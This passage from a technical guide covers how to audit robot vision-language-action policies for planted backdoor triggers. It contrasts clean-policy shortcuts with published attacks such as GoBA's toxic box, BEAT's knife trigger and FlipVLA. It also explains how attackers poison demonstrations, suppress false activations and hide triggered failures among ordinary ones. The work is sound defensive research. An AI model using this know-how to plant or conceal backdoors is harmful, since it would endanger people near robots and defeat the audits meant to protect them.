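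The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a shortcut as a model's reliance on a correlation that is irrelevant to its task. Some of these correlations exist in the world, as when water birds mostly appear in front of water. Others come from how people collected the data. Most of these are accidental, but some are deliberate, and the survey includes among them data poisoning and harmless cases such as watermarks that identify a model's owner. This fits Khaddaj and colleagues' view that a trigger is just another feature.

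Robot data are especially prone to accidental correlations. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot demonstrations that many laboratories recorded separately. Each laboratory's data cover a narrow range of scenes and tasks, and the scenes hardly overlap between laboratories. The background therefore often identifies the laboratory, and a policy can use it to predict the task. In a simulated test, three policies trained on the collection picked up a Coke can when instructed to put a spoon on a towel.

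They also worked out how strong such a correlation should be. Let $u$ stand for something relevant to the task, such as the requested object, and $v$ for something irrelevant, such as the camera angle. For two equally large sets of demonstrations with nothing in common, where $u$ and $v$ are independent within each set,

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

$\bar{I}$ is 0 if the camera angle reveals nothing about the task and 1 if it reveals everything. $C$ measures variety as the sum, in bits, of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ in both sets. If each set has one task and one camera angle, $C = 0$ and $\bar{I} = 1$. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each set, $C = 8$ and $\bar{I} = 1/3$. Poisoned demonstrations resemble a small extra set with very little variety, in which one object and one action always occur together.

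Xing and colleagues confirmed the effect on a real arm. They trained $\pi_0$ on two tasks, each filmed from a different angle, then tested it with the angles swapped. The policy tended to perform the task it had been trained on from that angle, and succeeded at the requested one only 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, removed the shortcut and raised success to 75%. More variety does not always help, though. When they increased the number of camera angles in simulation from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, a smaller VLA's success on new combinations fell to zero.

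### How strongly clean policies react

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest measurements, which cover ten clean policies on LIBERO tasks changed in seven ways, one at a time. The table shows success rates in percent for five of the policies and four of the changes. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster and more accurate version of OpenVLA, $\pi_0$-FAST is a variant of $\pi_0$ that produces actions as tokens, and UniVLA is another VLA with seven billion parameters.

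| Policy | Original scene | Camera moved | Different starting pose | New background | Objects added or target moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 80.0 | 34.3 |

A change that barely affects one policy can severely degrade another. New wallpaper lowers OpenVLA-OFT's score by less than 5 points and OpenVLA's by more than 50. When Fei and colleagues combined changes in pairs, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than the separate effects would predict. If a new object appears at the same time as new lighting, a drop caused by both may therefore be attributed to the object alone.

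These figures are out of date. Fei and colleagues later made the final benchmark harder by removing the easiest cases, and $\pi_0$ scored 53.6% overall on it. On the same benchmark, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a newer kind of policy and about 86% for $\pi_{0.5}$, the successor to $\pi_0$. With a changed starting pose, the new policy succeeded 96.2% of the time and $\pi_0$ only 6%. An auditor who judged a 2026 policy by 2025 figures would excuse far too many failures.

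Studies differ on how much extra objects harm performance. Fei and colleagues found that added objects alone caused only a marginal drop in five of their ten policies, including $\pi_0$, and that moving the target caused most of the decline. *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects in 6,000 simulated scenes, each with one to twelve irrelevant household objects placed so that the robot could still reach its target. Success fell from 71% to 47% for $\pi_0$ and from 74% to 48% for CogACT, another VLA. In one scene the robot took a screwdriver instead of a spoon. On a real arm, a single extra object was sometimes enough to make $\pi_0$ go for the wrong object.

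A likely explanation is that the LIBERO policies had memorised where the target stands. A policy that always reaches for the same spot will ignore a new mug elsewhere on the table, but it will also miss the target if someone moves it. In the more varied scenes of Rasouli and colleagues, the policies had to find the object, and other objects could confuse them. An auditor should therefore not assume that a policy that ignores added objects in LIBERO will also ignore them in a kitchen.

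The study also measured collisions, defined as any contact with an irrelevant object. $\pi_0$ hit an irrelevant object in 84% of scenes and CogACT in 87%. Steering around a glass is the standard example of a proper contextual response, but these clean policies mostly failed to avoid objects. If a policy avoids one particular object but hits the others, the auditor should investigate why.

Guru and colleagues found similar confusion in policies that had received no training on the test scenes. With five or more objects near the target, success fell by over half compared with a clear table. In cluttered scenes, the policies acted on the wrong object 30% of the time. To check their simulator, they compared it with 295 trials on real robots. The five policies ranked in the same order in both, and their success rates had a correlation of 0.79.

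### When a familiar object overrides the instruction

Handling the wrong object is more worrying when the robot does it skilfully and ignores the user's request. The toxic box attack produces this behaviour, but so do clean policies in familiar scenes. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave clean policies new but feasible instructions in scenes from their training. On average, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the requested task 13.2% of the time and the old training task 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT's averages were 0.4% and 78.6%. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of the standard LIBERO tasks, because it could usually infer the task from the scene.

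They then removed the object that belonged to the old task. Averaged over three policies, success at the requested task rose from 20% to 40%. The presence of one household object had made clean policies abandon their instructions, and removing it partly restored the requested behaviour. An auditor looking for a trigger would hope to find this same pattern. The effect can also be as reliable as an attack. In the tests that asked for a different item, OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task 97.6% of the time, about as often as the backdoored $\pi_0$ moved the toxic box.

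The clean policies returned to an object they had learned to pick up in that scene, whereas nobody had a legitimate reason to demonstrate moving the toxic box. The operator may not know what the demonstrations contained, so the auditor will need the training data to tell the two cases apart.

Sometimes a policy that seems to respond to an object is responding to its location. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another one and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six clean policies went almost exclusively to the spot where the requested object had stood during training, and so they grasped whatever was there now. $\pi_{0.5}$ did better but still reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 runs. If an arm keeps picking up a red mug that nobody asked for, the auditor should move the mug and put something else in its place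 before calling the mug a trigger. If the arm then picks up the replacement, it was responding to the location.

These policies ignore instructions in different ways. When Zhang, Li and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different item, OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies still moved towards the old target. The $\pi_0$ family usually went to where the newly requested item had stood in its own training scenes. Someone who saw only the final grasp could easily mistake either behaviour for a planted goal. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues replaced an instruction with random letters, the arm still fetched the salad dressing. The instruction test therefore flags many clean policies too.

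### How surprising one reaction should be

The baseline matters because evidence for a backdoor is only as strong as the contrast between tampered and clean policies. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{planted} \mid \text{reaction})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{reaction})} = \frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{clean})} \times \frac{P(\text{reaction} \mid \text{planted})}{P(\text{reaction} \mid \text{clean})}$$

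"Planted" here means that someone has made this particular condition a trigger. The last fraction measures how much a reaction should change the auditor's belief, and its denominator is the baseline.

*FlipVLA* (2026), a study of an attack on the VLA GR00T N1.7, includes the necessary control. With a red mug in the scene, the clean policy failed in 20 of 400 rollouts (5%) and the backdoored one in 370 (92.5%), so a single failure beside the mug multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 18.5. A failure of $\pi_0$ after a change in its starting pose is much weaker evidence. The clean policy fails in 93.4% of such cases, so even a backdoor that worked every time could raise the odds by a factor of only 1.07. An attacker who used the starting pose to trigger failures in $\pi_0$ could therefore hide them among the failures expected of the clean policy.

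A more specific description of the reaction usually gives stronger evidence. Many clean policies fail when a strange box appears, but few would carry it to the right-hand side of the table. The auditor should therefore record what the robot did as well as whether it failed. A person or the simulator should record this, because vision-language models are poor at it. The best model Guru and colleagues tried correctly classified the outcome of at most 63% of one policy's rollouts. Some models often reported contact when the gripper had touched nothing.

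Changes in behaviour need a suitable baseline. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a robustness benchmark, compares each policy with its own performance in unaltered scenes. This avoids attributing a policy's general weakness to an object, but a second policy, trained on trusted data, gives a better idea of how clean models react to the same object. One such policy may not be enough. In the study by Rasouli and colleagues, CogACT shared only about 45% of its successes with $\pi_0$, although their average scores were nearly equal.

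Agreement between policies can mislead as well. Guru and colleagues compared three policies with different designs on 1,000 cluttered scenes. All three succeeded together in 38 scenes, compared with the 5.5 expected if their successes were independent, so the same scenes were clearly easy or hard for all of them. All three were trained on DROID, a large set of robot demonstrations in which fewer than a fifth of sampled scenes had four or more objects near the target. Policies trained on the same data can share accidental habits, and if an attacker has poisoned that data, a comparison policy trained on it may have the backdoor too.

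## Testing the policy with paired scenes

Once the auditor has a response table and a clean baseline, they can test the policy itself. The basic test is a pair of rollouts whose scenes differ in only one object or property.

The auditor first chooses candidate objects and runs paired scenes with and without each one. If an object changes the robot's behaviour, the auditor tests it further by swapping it for similar objects, varying its size, colour, position and number, and changing the instruction. The auditor then compares the results with the response table.

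### Choosing the objects

The first candidates come from the rows of the response table, because each row contains a prediction that an auditor can check with a pair of rollouts. For the last row, which covers everything else, the auditor needs an inventory of what turns up in the kitchen, including packaging, cleaning products, phones and clothes. The auditor should not shorten this list by guessing what matters, because such guesses can be wrong. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a clean grasping policy that succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. A person standing close to the table made almost no difference, but changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut success to about 10%.

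The inventory should also list objects in more than one state, such as drawers open and shut, and jars with and without lids. An and colleagues name an open drawer as a possible trigger, along with the upside-down cup. Automated search, the subject of the next section, can add candidates that people might not think of.

### Running the pairs

The auditor runs the policy with and without each candidate object, keeping the task, the instruction, the arm's starting pose, the lighting and the position of everything else the same. In a simulator, the auditor can also fix the random numbers that a policy like $\pi_0$ uses to sample its actions. On a real arm, it helps to alternate runs with and without the object, so that fading daylight does not affect one kind more than the other.

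Pairing saves work because some scenes are harder than others, and a hard scene is hard for both members of a pair. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ be the robot's scores with and without the object, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_1 - Y_0) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

If paired runs have a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$, the auditor needs only a fifth as many runs as with unpaired scenes, where $\rho = 0$, to reach the same precision. *WhatIf* (2026), which compares alternative robot plans within the same simulated situation, reports the same reduction.

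Some pairs should consist of two identical scenes, to show how much the results vary when nothing changes. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reran five policies from the same starting scenes in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed tasks. They sorted failures into bad plans, such as going for the wrong object, and badly executed movements. With fifty rollouts per task, the frequency of each kind differed by 6 percentage points on average between the original runs and the reruns. The response table's "ordinary variation" has to come from a comparison like this.

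The auditor should record the arm's path, the first object it touches and where it puts things down. Watching only for an arm reaching towards the trigger could miss a backdoor, because a planted trigger can change a rollout without the arm touching it. In one version of GoBA, the toxic-box attack, Zhou and colleagues used a packaged cookie as the trigger and trained the robot to pick up the requested item as usual but put it down in the wrong place. The instructed task failed in 99.0% of triggered rollouts. The robot took the item to the attacker's chosen spot in 49.3% of them and touched nothing in 29.6%.

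Some policies also write out their reasoning, but that text can't replace a record of the movement. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a test of three driving models on real road scenes with one object edited out. The models' written reasoning no longer mentioned the missing object, but their planned paths did not always follow the new reasoning.

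### Why the runs drift apart, and how replay helps

Suppose a mug at the back of the table makes the arm start two centimetres further to the left. The next pair of images then differs in the arm's position as well as the mug, and the policy's second chunk of actions responds to both. A few seconds later, one arm may have nudged the soup tin while the other has not, and from then on the two robots face different tasks.

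If everything else is identical, the mug still caused the whole difference, though mostly indirectly. On a real arm, conditions are never identical, and a small random difference in the first movement can grow in the same way. A single pair that ends differently is therefore weak evidence that the mug was the cause.

The auditor can isolate the object's direct effect by replaying the same actions with and without it. Zhan and colleagues did this when they built BEAT, the attack that makes a household agent put a knife on the sofa. They recorded the agent's actions up to the moment the knife came into view, then repeated those actions in the same scene with the knife removed. The two resulting images differed only in the knife, and the agent had the same history in both cases. They used these pairs to train the backdoor, but an auditor can test for one by giving the policy both images and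 comparing the actions it chooses next.

A policy that samples its actions needs several samples from each image. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, provide a suitable measure. They draw $K$ chunks of $T$ actions from each image and average the differences, which in slightly simplified form gives

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\left(a^{k}_{t,i}-\tilde a^{\,k}_{t,i}\right)^2}$$

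Here $a$ and $\tilde a$ are the actions chosen for the two images, $i$ runs over the components of an action, and the weights $w_i$ set which components count. Hancock and colleagues counted only changes in the gripper's position. Randomly sampled actions differ even for the same image, so an auditor should also compute $\Delta$ for an image against itself and check how much the value for the two different images exceeds that baseline.

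In a simulator, the auditor can skip the replay by saving the scene's state, adding the object and querying the policy for its next actions. This is worth doing at several points in the task. For example, a test run while the gripper is empty can't reveal that a policy drops its load when it sees a blue cube.

Replay works only as long as the object has no physical effect. If the recorded path runs through the spot where a glass now stands, the arm will knock it over. Replay also shows only how the object affects one decision, not what follows from it. The slight drift that *FlowHijack* produces might look trivial in any one chunk, but it ends in a missed grasp. An auditor therefore needs replay to find when an object starts to affect the policy's decisions, and complete rollouts to measure how much it changes the outcome.

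### How far a planted response spreads

Once an object has changed the robot's behaviour in repeated pairs, the auditor tests similar objects, changing one property at a time. For a packaged cookie, these might be the same packet in a plain wrapper, a larger packet with the same print, and a different snack of about the same size.

Zhou and colleagues provide the main evidence on how planted responses behave in such tests. They trained several backdoored versions of OpenVLA on the Object suite, each triggered by a different version of the cookie, and tested them with other versions. Poisoned demonstrations again made up 10% of the data. The wrappers were the original print, plain black, plain white and random noise. The table gives the main results in percent.

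| Trigger in training | Trigger in the test | Instructed task failed | Attacker's goal completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wrapper | Original wrapper | 97.5 | 62.3 |
| Original wrapper | Noise wrapper | 93.2 | 56.5 |
| Noise wrapper | Noise wrapper | 100.0 | 73.1 |
| Noise wrapper | Original wrapper | 93.9 | 48.2 |
| Largest cookie | Largest cookie | 98.4 | 47.7 |
| Largest cookie | Ordinary cookie | 98.9 | 47.9 |
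| One cookie | Two cookies | 95.5 | 55.0 |
| One cookie | Three cookies | 95.5 | 27.2 |

The model trained on the original wrapper and the one trained on random noise each responded to the other's trigger, but not to the plain wrappers. A plain wrapper can still be an effective trigger, since the model trained on white completed the attacker's goal in 77.3% of rollouts with a white wrapper, the highest figure of the four. Perhaps the first two models had learned to respond to a busy texture, which the original print and the noise share, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

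Size mattered even more. The cookies were 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the original length (0.1%, 12.5%, 100% and 337.5% of the original volume). Each model responded only to the size it had been trained on, except that the model trained on the largest cookie also responded to the original size.

The paper's abstract reports that size has "surprisingly little effect", meaning that an attacker can train the policy with a cookie of any of these sizes and the backdoor will work about equally well. This doesn't mean an auditor can test with any size. An auditor who puts a family pack on the worktop could wrongly clear a policy that responds to the single-serving packet.

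With extra cookies on the table, three in all, the robot completed the attacker's goal less than half as often, but it still failed the user's task 95.5% of the time. In some runs the arm swung back and forth between two cookies. In others it picked up the right one and then stopped moving, possibly because the policy misidentified another cookie near the starting place as the one the arm had already lifted.

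Position seems to matter less, at least for an attack trained on varied scenes. In BEAT's training scenes, the knives were in plausible places such as kitchen tables. When Zhan and colleagues put knives in bathrooms, gardens, garages, supermarkets and hallways, the backdoor still activated in 92.3% of cases.

An audit therefore cannot rule out a kind of object as a trigger by testing only one example. The auditor should test the actual products on the site, in every pack size, along with a few nonsensical substitutes, such as a box covered in random noise.

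### Whether odd boundaries reveal an attacker

An auditor might take boundaries this strange as a sign of an attacker. No purpose explains why a robot should respond to a printed wrapper and to random noise but not to a white wrapper, or why it should ignore a half-length version of the same packet.

However, an arbitrary boundary does not show that anyone planted the response. Each GoBA model learned from one version of the cookie, and a policy that has seen only one version of an object may learn to respond only to that version. The same can happen with honest demonstrations. If the staff who recorded them used one red mug throughout, a clean policy may also reach only for mugs of a similar shade or size. Zhou and colleagues report no test that would settle this, such as changing the size and label of the soup tin and checking whether a clean policy's response has equally odd limits.

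An attacker can also train a policy not to react when the trigger is absent. In BEAT, Zhan and colleagues counted a false activation when the agent's written reasoning referred to the trigger although none had appeared, as in "I see a knife in the environment". Without training on matched images with and without the knife or vase, false activations ranged from 7% to 81% across three models. Ordinary acceptance tests would probably reveal such an attack. Training on the matched images reduced false activations to zero for both models that received it, each tested on 100 trigger-free scenarios in each of two simulated environments.

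BEAT's zero comes from test scenes that had no trigger but were not designed to contain look-alikes, so it is unknown how the agent would react to a letter opener or a toy knife. An auditor who found a suspicious response to knives would need to test both.

So the shape of the boundary doesn't settle whether a trigger was planted, because benign but narrow training can produce a ragged boundary and a careful attack can produce a clean one. The strength of the response doesn't settle it either, since Fang and colleagues found that familiar objects reliably pull policies with no planted trigger away from their instructions. The boundary still helps describe what the policy responds to, which the auditor will need when searching the training data for the source of the response.

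### Changing the instruction and consulting the table

The auditor next keeps the object in place and changes the instruction, because a trigger may work in only some tasks. When Zhou and colleagues reduced the poisoned share of the data to 2%, every task still had at least one poisoned demonstration, and the attack worked in all of them. At 1%, only half of the tasks had one, and the attack worked only in those. An auditor who tested the object with a single instruction at 1% would have had an even chance of picking a task in which it did nothing.

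The wording of the instructions should vary as well. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) tested policies with rephrased instructions, spelling mistakes, other languages and more or less detail. An audit can use the same variations. A robot that stops for a hand near the gripper should do so whether the user writes in English or Spanish. If changing the language removes the response, the response depends partly on the wording.

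The auditor can now compare the response table with what the object changes, how often, in which versions and under which instructions. If the arm stops whenever the striped marker is on the bench, whatever the instruction, and starts again when staff remove it, its behavior matches the operator's rule. If the arm fails to slow down for a person, the policy has a defect but not a trigger. If it puts the soup in the wrong place whenever one brand of cookie is in view, it violates the table's row for everything else. That response needs an explanation, and the auditor should run the same pairs on a clean comparison policy before looking for an attacker.

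### Real kitchens and simulators

Tests on the real robot in its real kitchen need the least interpretation, but they are slow. Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 trials on a real arm to measure how twelve changes affected two policies, with at least twenty trials for each combination. At twenty trials per object, testing one policy on 500 objects would take 10,000 trials. Each estimate would still be rough, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points for a policy that succeeds 65% of the time. Real tests with knives, hot pans and people can also cause the harm that the audit is supposed to prevent.

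A physics simulator avoids the danger and can restore exactly the same starting scene as often as the auditor likes. Its main drawback is the preparation it requires. Choromanski and colleagues point out that someone has to find or build a digital model of every object, that soft objects and people are hard to simulate, and that making the simulated images match real ones can take months of expert work. The cookie tests also suggest that an approximate digital copy of a packet may fail to activate a backdoor that depends on the packet's exact print or size, which would lead the auditor to wrongly clear the real packet.

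### Edited images

Editing the camera image takes much less work. BYOVLA, a method from Hancock and colleagues, edits images to make clean policies more robust. A vision-language model lists the objects irrelevant to the task, and a second model outlines them. The method then blurs each object in turn and measures how much the policy's next actions change. If the gripper's planned movement shifts by more than about 2 millimetres, an image editor removes that object before the image goes to the policy.

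Hancock and colleagues tested BYOVLA on a real arm told to put a carrot on a yellow plate. The arm was controlled by Octo, a small VLA with 93 million parameters, which succeeded 67% of the time on a clear worktop. Adding five irrelevant objects, among them an orange, a towel and a knife, sharply reduced the success rate. BYOVLA restored it to its original level by editing out of the image only the objects that affected the policy. Editing out all five did not restore it, and Hancock and colleagues think this is because Octo's training scenes contained clutter, so an image with none was unlike the scenes it was trained on.

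An auditor can use the blurring step by itself, taking an image from a rollout that went wrong and blurring one object at a time to see which blurs change the next action. For Octo, the measurements and edits together took about two seconds per image. Because editing an image can disturb the policy, the auditor should also blur a patch of bare worktop the same size as the object. If blurring the object changes the action more than blurring the worktop does, that is evidence that the policy is responding to the object.

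Image editors can also add objects. Majumdar and colleagues used plain-language instructions to have an image editor add a bin, a laptop or a person to pictures of the worktop. They measured how far each edited picture was from the training pictures in the policy's internal representation and predicted, without running the policy on the edited pictures, that it would fail on the distant ones. Their predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other.

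Measuring a scene's novelty works for clean policies because they tend to fail on scenes unlike their training data, but a backdoored policy was trained on many examples of its trigger. If the comparison pictures include the poisoned ones, a scene with the trigger may count as familiar and pass. An auditor should therefore use the edited pictures to compare actions, as BYOVLA does, rather than to measure novelty.

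Edited images also have physical limits. Majumdar and colleagues edited the overhead and wrist views separately, so the new object's shape and position were inconsistent between the two. They also used only the first image of each run. Editing can't show the policy a change that the camera doesn't see, such as a tin that is heavier than it should be.

### Learned video simulators

A learned video simulator can turn an edited picture into a complete rollout. It takes the current images and the robot's planned movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to those, and the cycle repeats. Choromanski and colleagues built one from Google's Veo 2 and compared its results with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. To test their best policy, they changed the background, added small or large soft toys, or asked for an unfamiliar object. The simulator ranked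 these changes almost correctly by how much they hurt the policy, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success.

The researchers also used it to look for dangerous behaviour. The simulated arm touched a person's hand when instructed to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a laptop with scissors still inside when instructed to close it. The real robot did the same when the researchers recreated the scenes with props. This order also makes sense for an audit, because the search for dangerous behaviour happens in the simulator and only a few cases need confirming on the real robot.

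The simulator had obvious faults. It predicted success rates that were too low, its rollouts lasted only eight seconds, and in one of them an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. A general bias towards failure does little harm in a paired test because, as *WhatIf* notes, errors that both branches share cancel out. But an object that appears in only one of the two videos could look exactly like the effect of a trigger.

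Newer simulators predict average success very well. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes one that ran eight OpenVLA-OFT policies from the same 300 starting scenes as LIBERO. It ranked all eight correctly, and its predicted success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 with real-robot results over 540 evaluations of six policies. But that simulator received a fixed sequence of actions for each evaluation, so the evaluations did not test how a policy reacts to generated images, which an auditor needs to know.

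A simulator can predict a policy's average success well but still mispredict how a change in the scene will affect it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues chose 60 pairs of RoboTwin scenes in which a small change in an object's position, angle or size had a large effect on a policy's success, and ran them in seven learned simulators. In 95.2% of the 420 comparisons, the simulator understated the effect. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Four simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. Because they picked pairs with large real effects, errors were more likely to be understatements. Even so, the best simulator got the direction of the effect right in only 59% of pairs that differed in angle.

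According to *GigaWorld-1* (2026), the main difficulty is keeping cause and effect intact over a long rollout, rather than producing convincing video. An auditor can reduce this problem by concentrating on the first few chunks of actions. A backdoored policy shown a convincing toxic box should turn towards it at once, before errors build up in the simulation. However, a generated video in which nothing happens is weak evidence that nothing would happen in the real kitchen.

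### How many rollouts to run

Suppose that the auditor has 500 objects, runs five rollouts with each, and flags an object if the task fails at least four times. If each rollout fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of a flag is

$$P(\text{flag}) = 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

| Failure rate with the object present | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 5%, ordinary failures only | 0.003% |
| 30%, a distracting object | 3.1% |
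| 50%, an unreliable trigger | 18.8% |
| 97%, a reliable trigger | 99.2% |

Chance alone causes few false alarms. If all 500 objects were harmless and the policy failed 5% of the time anyway, about one audit in 67 would produce one. Distracting objects cause many more. If 100 of the 500 raise the failure rate to 30%, each audit will flag about three of them.

A second round removes most of these. The auditor runs ten more rollouts with each flagged object and keeps the flag if at least eight fail. A distractor with a 30% failure rate passes about 0.16% of the time, and the reliable trigger passes 99.7% of the time. But a natural trigger that makes nearly every rollout fail will pass both rounds as easily as a planted one.

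The rule also requires a policy that usually succeeds. The unmodified OpenVLA fails 46% of LIBERO's Long tasks, and at that rate the rule would flag about 72 of 500 harmless objects. For such a policy, it is better to count only the pairs in which one run succeeded and the other failed. If the object has no effect, the failure is equally likely to occur in the run with the object or the run without it, so the chance that it occurs with the object in all of ten such pairs is 1 in 1,024.

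The chance of catching a trigger also depends on how the auditor spreads the five rollouts across tasks. Suppose a trigger always works in half of the tasks and never in the rest, much like GoBA with 1% poisoned data, and there are no ordinary failures. If all five rollouts use one task chosen at random from ten, the auditor flags the object half the time. If they use five different tasks, the chance falls to about 10%, because the trigger must work in at least four of them. It is safer to run several rollouts in each of several tasks and apply the rule to each task separately, even though this multiplies the work.

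### What the tests leave uncovered

Testing 500 objects one at a time takes 2,500 rollouts, plus the controls. Some published triggers work only when two or more conditions hold at once, as Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) describe in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*. The same 500 objects form

$$\binom{500}{2} = \frac{500 \times 499}{2} = 124{,}750$$

pairs. Five rollouts for each pair would come to 623,750, or about 433 days of continuous work for one arm at a minute per rollout. A large simulation could manage this, but there are more than 20 million groups of three.

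Putting many objects on the table at once would save time. A scene with ten objects contains 45 pairs, so roughly 2,800 scenes could in principle include every pair. But clutter also makes clean policies fail, so a failure in such a scene is weak evidence of a planted trigger. The auditor would have to look for a specific, repeated movement instead. Extra objects can also interfere with the trigger, as the three cookies did.

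An inventory of objects also misses other kinds of triggers, such as the arm's starting pose. Zhan and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the arrangement of objects, or an event such as an apple falling to the ground.

An auditor may still want a single figure for how safe the policy is. If 300 independent rollouts produce no failures, the highest failure rate $p$ that is compatible with this at 95% confidence satisfies

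$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

which gives $p \approx 1\%$. For BEAT's 100 scenarios without a false activation, the same calculation gives about 3%. These limits apply only to scenes drawn in the same way as those in the test. If none of the 300 rollouts had an upside-down cup in view, they put no limit on how often the policy fails when it sees one, and anyone in the kitchen can turn a cup over.

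## Reconstructing possible triggers by optimisation

Paired scenes can reveal only the triggers that an auditor thinks to try. In trigger inversion, the auditor instead chooses a suspicious result, and an optimisation algorithm searches for a change to the input that reliably produces it.

The method comes from research on image classifiers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitions of TrojAI, a backdoor research programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency. But the method also finds many triggers that nobody planted, and robots lack much of what makes it work for classifiers.

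### Neural Cleanse

The standard recipe dates from 2019, when Wang, Yao and colleagues published *Neural Cleanse*. They describe a trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which sets how much of the pattern to use at each place. Adding the trigger to an image $x$ gives

$$x'_{i,j} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j}$$

Where the mask is 0 the pixel keeps its colour, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. The defender picks a label $y_t$ and adjusts the mask and the pattern together, over a set of clean images, to minimise

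$$\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

The first term is large when the classifier $f$ gives any answer other than $y_t$. The second is the size of the trigger, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

A search like this nearly always finds a trigger, even without a backdoor, because pasting a large enough picture of a cat over a photograph will make a classifier output "cat". Wang and colleagues therefore repeat the search for every label and compare the sizes of the triggers it finds. A backdoor lets a small change to the image produce one particular label, so that label should need an unusually small trigger.

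Suppose a classifier has seven labels, and the smallest triggers found for them cover 12, 52, 55, 60, 64, 69 and 75 pixels. The median is 60. The distances from it are 48, 8, 5, 0, 4, 9 and 15, and their own median is 8. The anomaly index divides each distance by 1.4826 times this second median, a constant that puts the index on the scale of a normal distribution. For the 12-pixel trigger it is

$$\frac{|12-60|}{1.4826 \times 8} \approx 4.0$$

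Any label with an unusually small trigger and an index above 2 counts as infected. The next smallest trigger, at 52 pixels, has an index of 0.7.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, along with clean versions of each. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean one stayed below 2. The method was less exact at identifying the label the attacker had chosen. In one face recogniser with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right label and 23 others.

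The recovered triggers worked at least as well as the originals but did not always look like them. In the digit classifier, the attacker's white square had a size of 16, and the recovered trigger had a size of 12 and was in the same corner. In one face recogniser, the original covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered trigger had a size of 311, was elsewhere in the image and looked different. The search returns the smallest input that sets off the behaviour, so an auditor should not treat the result as a picture of the attacker's object.

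### False alarms from clean models

The outlier rule assumes that planted triggers are small and natural ones are large. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found in *EX-RAY* that neither assumption holds reliably. They used models from TrojAI, whose organisers trained hundreds of classifiers, planted backdoors in half of them, and asked research teams to identify the backdoored ones. In the second round, the models classified synthetic traffic signs pasted onto street scenes.

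Up to 40% of that round's 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. In one clean model, two classes of sign were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A patch resembling the second sign's symbol was enough to make the model classify the first sign as the second. ABS, another inversion method, found the patch and wrongly reported the model as backdoored. Neural Cleanse made the same mistake.

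The planted polygons in that round covered from 85 to 3,200 pixels. A scanner that looks only for small triggers will miss the large ones, but when Liu, Shen and colleagues let ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it raised false alarms on over 400 of the 552 clean models. Large triggers are normal for robots, because a mug or a box used as a trigger takes up a good part of the camera image.

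### Comparing a trigger with the difference between two classes

EX-RAY takes a trigger that a scanner such as ABS has already found and checks whether it consists of the features that normally distinguish the two classes. A patch that turns one octagonal sign into the other by imitating its symbol should count as natural, but a purple polygon unrelated to either sign should not.

The method runs clean images of the original class $V$ and the class the trigger produces, $T$, through the network up to a chosen inner layer. It then looks for the smallest set of features in that layer that separates the classes. Copying the values of these features from a $T$ image into a $V$ image must make the network classify the $V$ image as $T$, and copying them from $V$ into $T$ must make it classify the $T$ image as $V$. The result is a list of numbers $M_1$, one for each feature, where 1 means the feature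 has to be copied, 0 means it doesn't, and a value in between means the method mixes the values from the two images.

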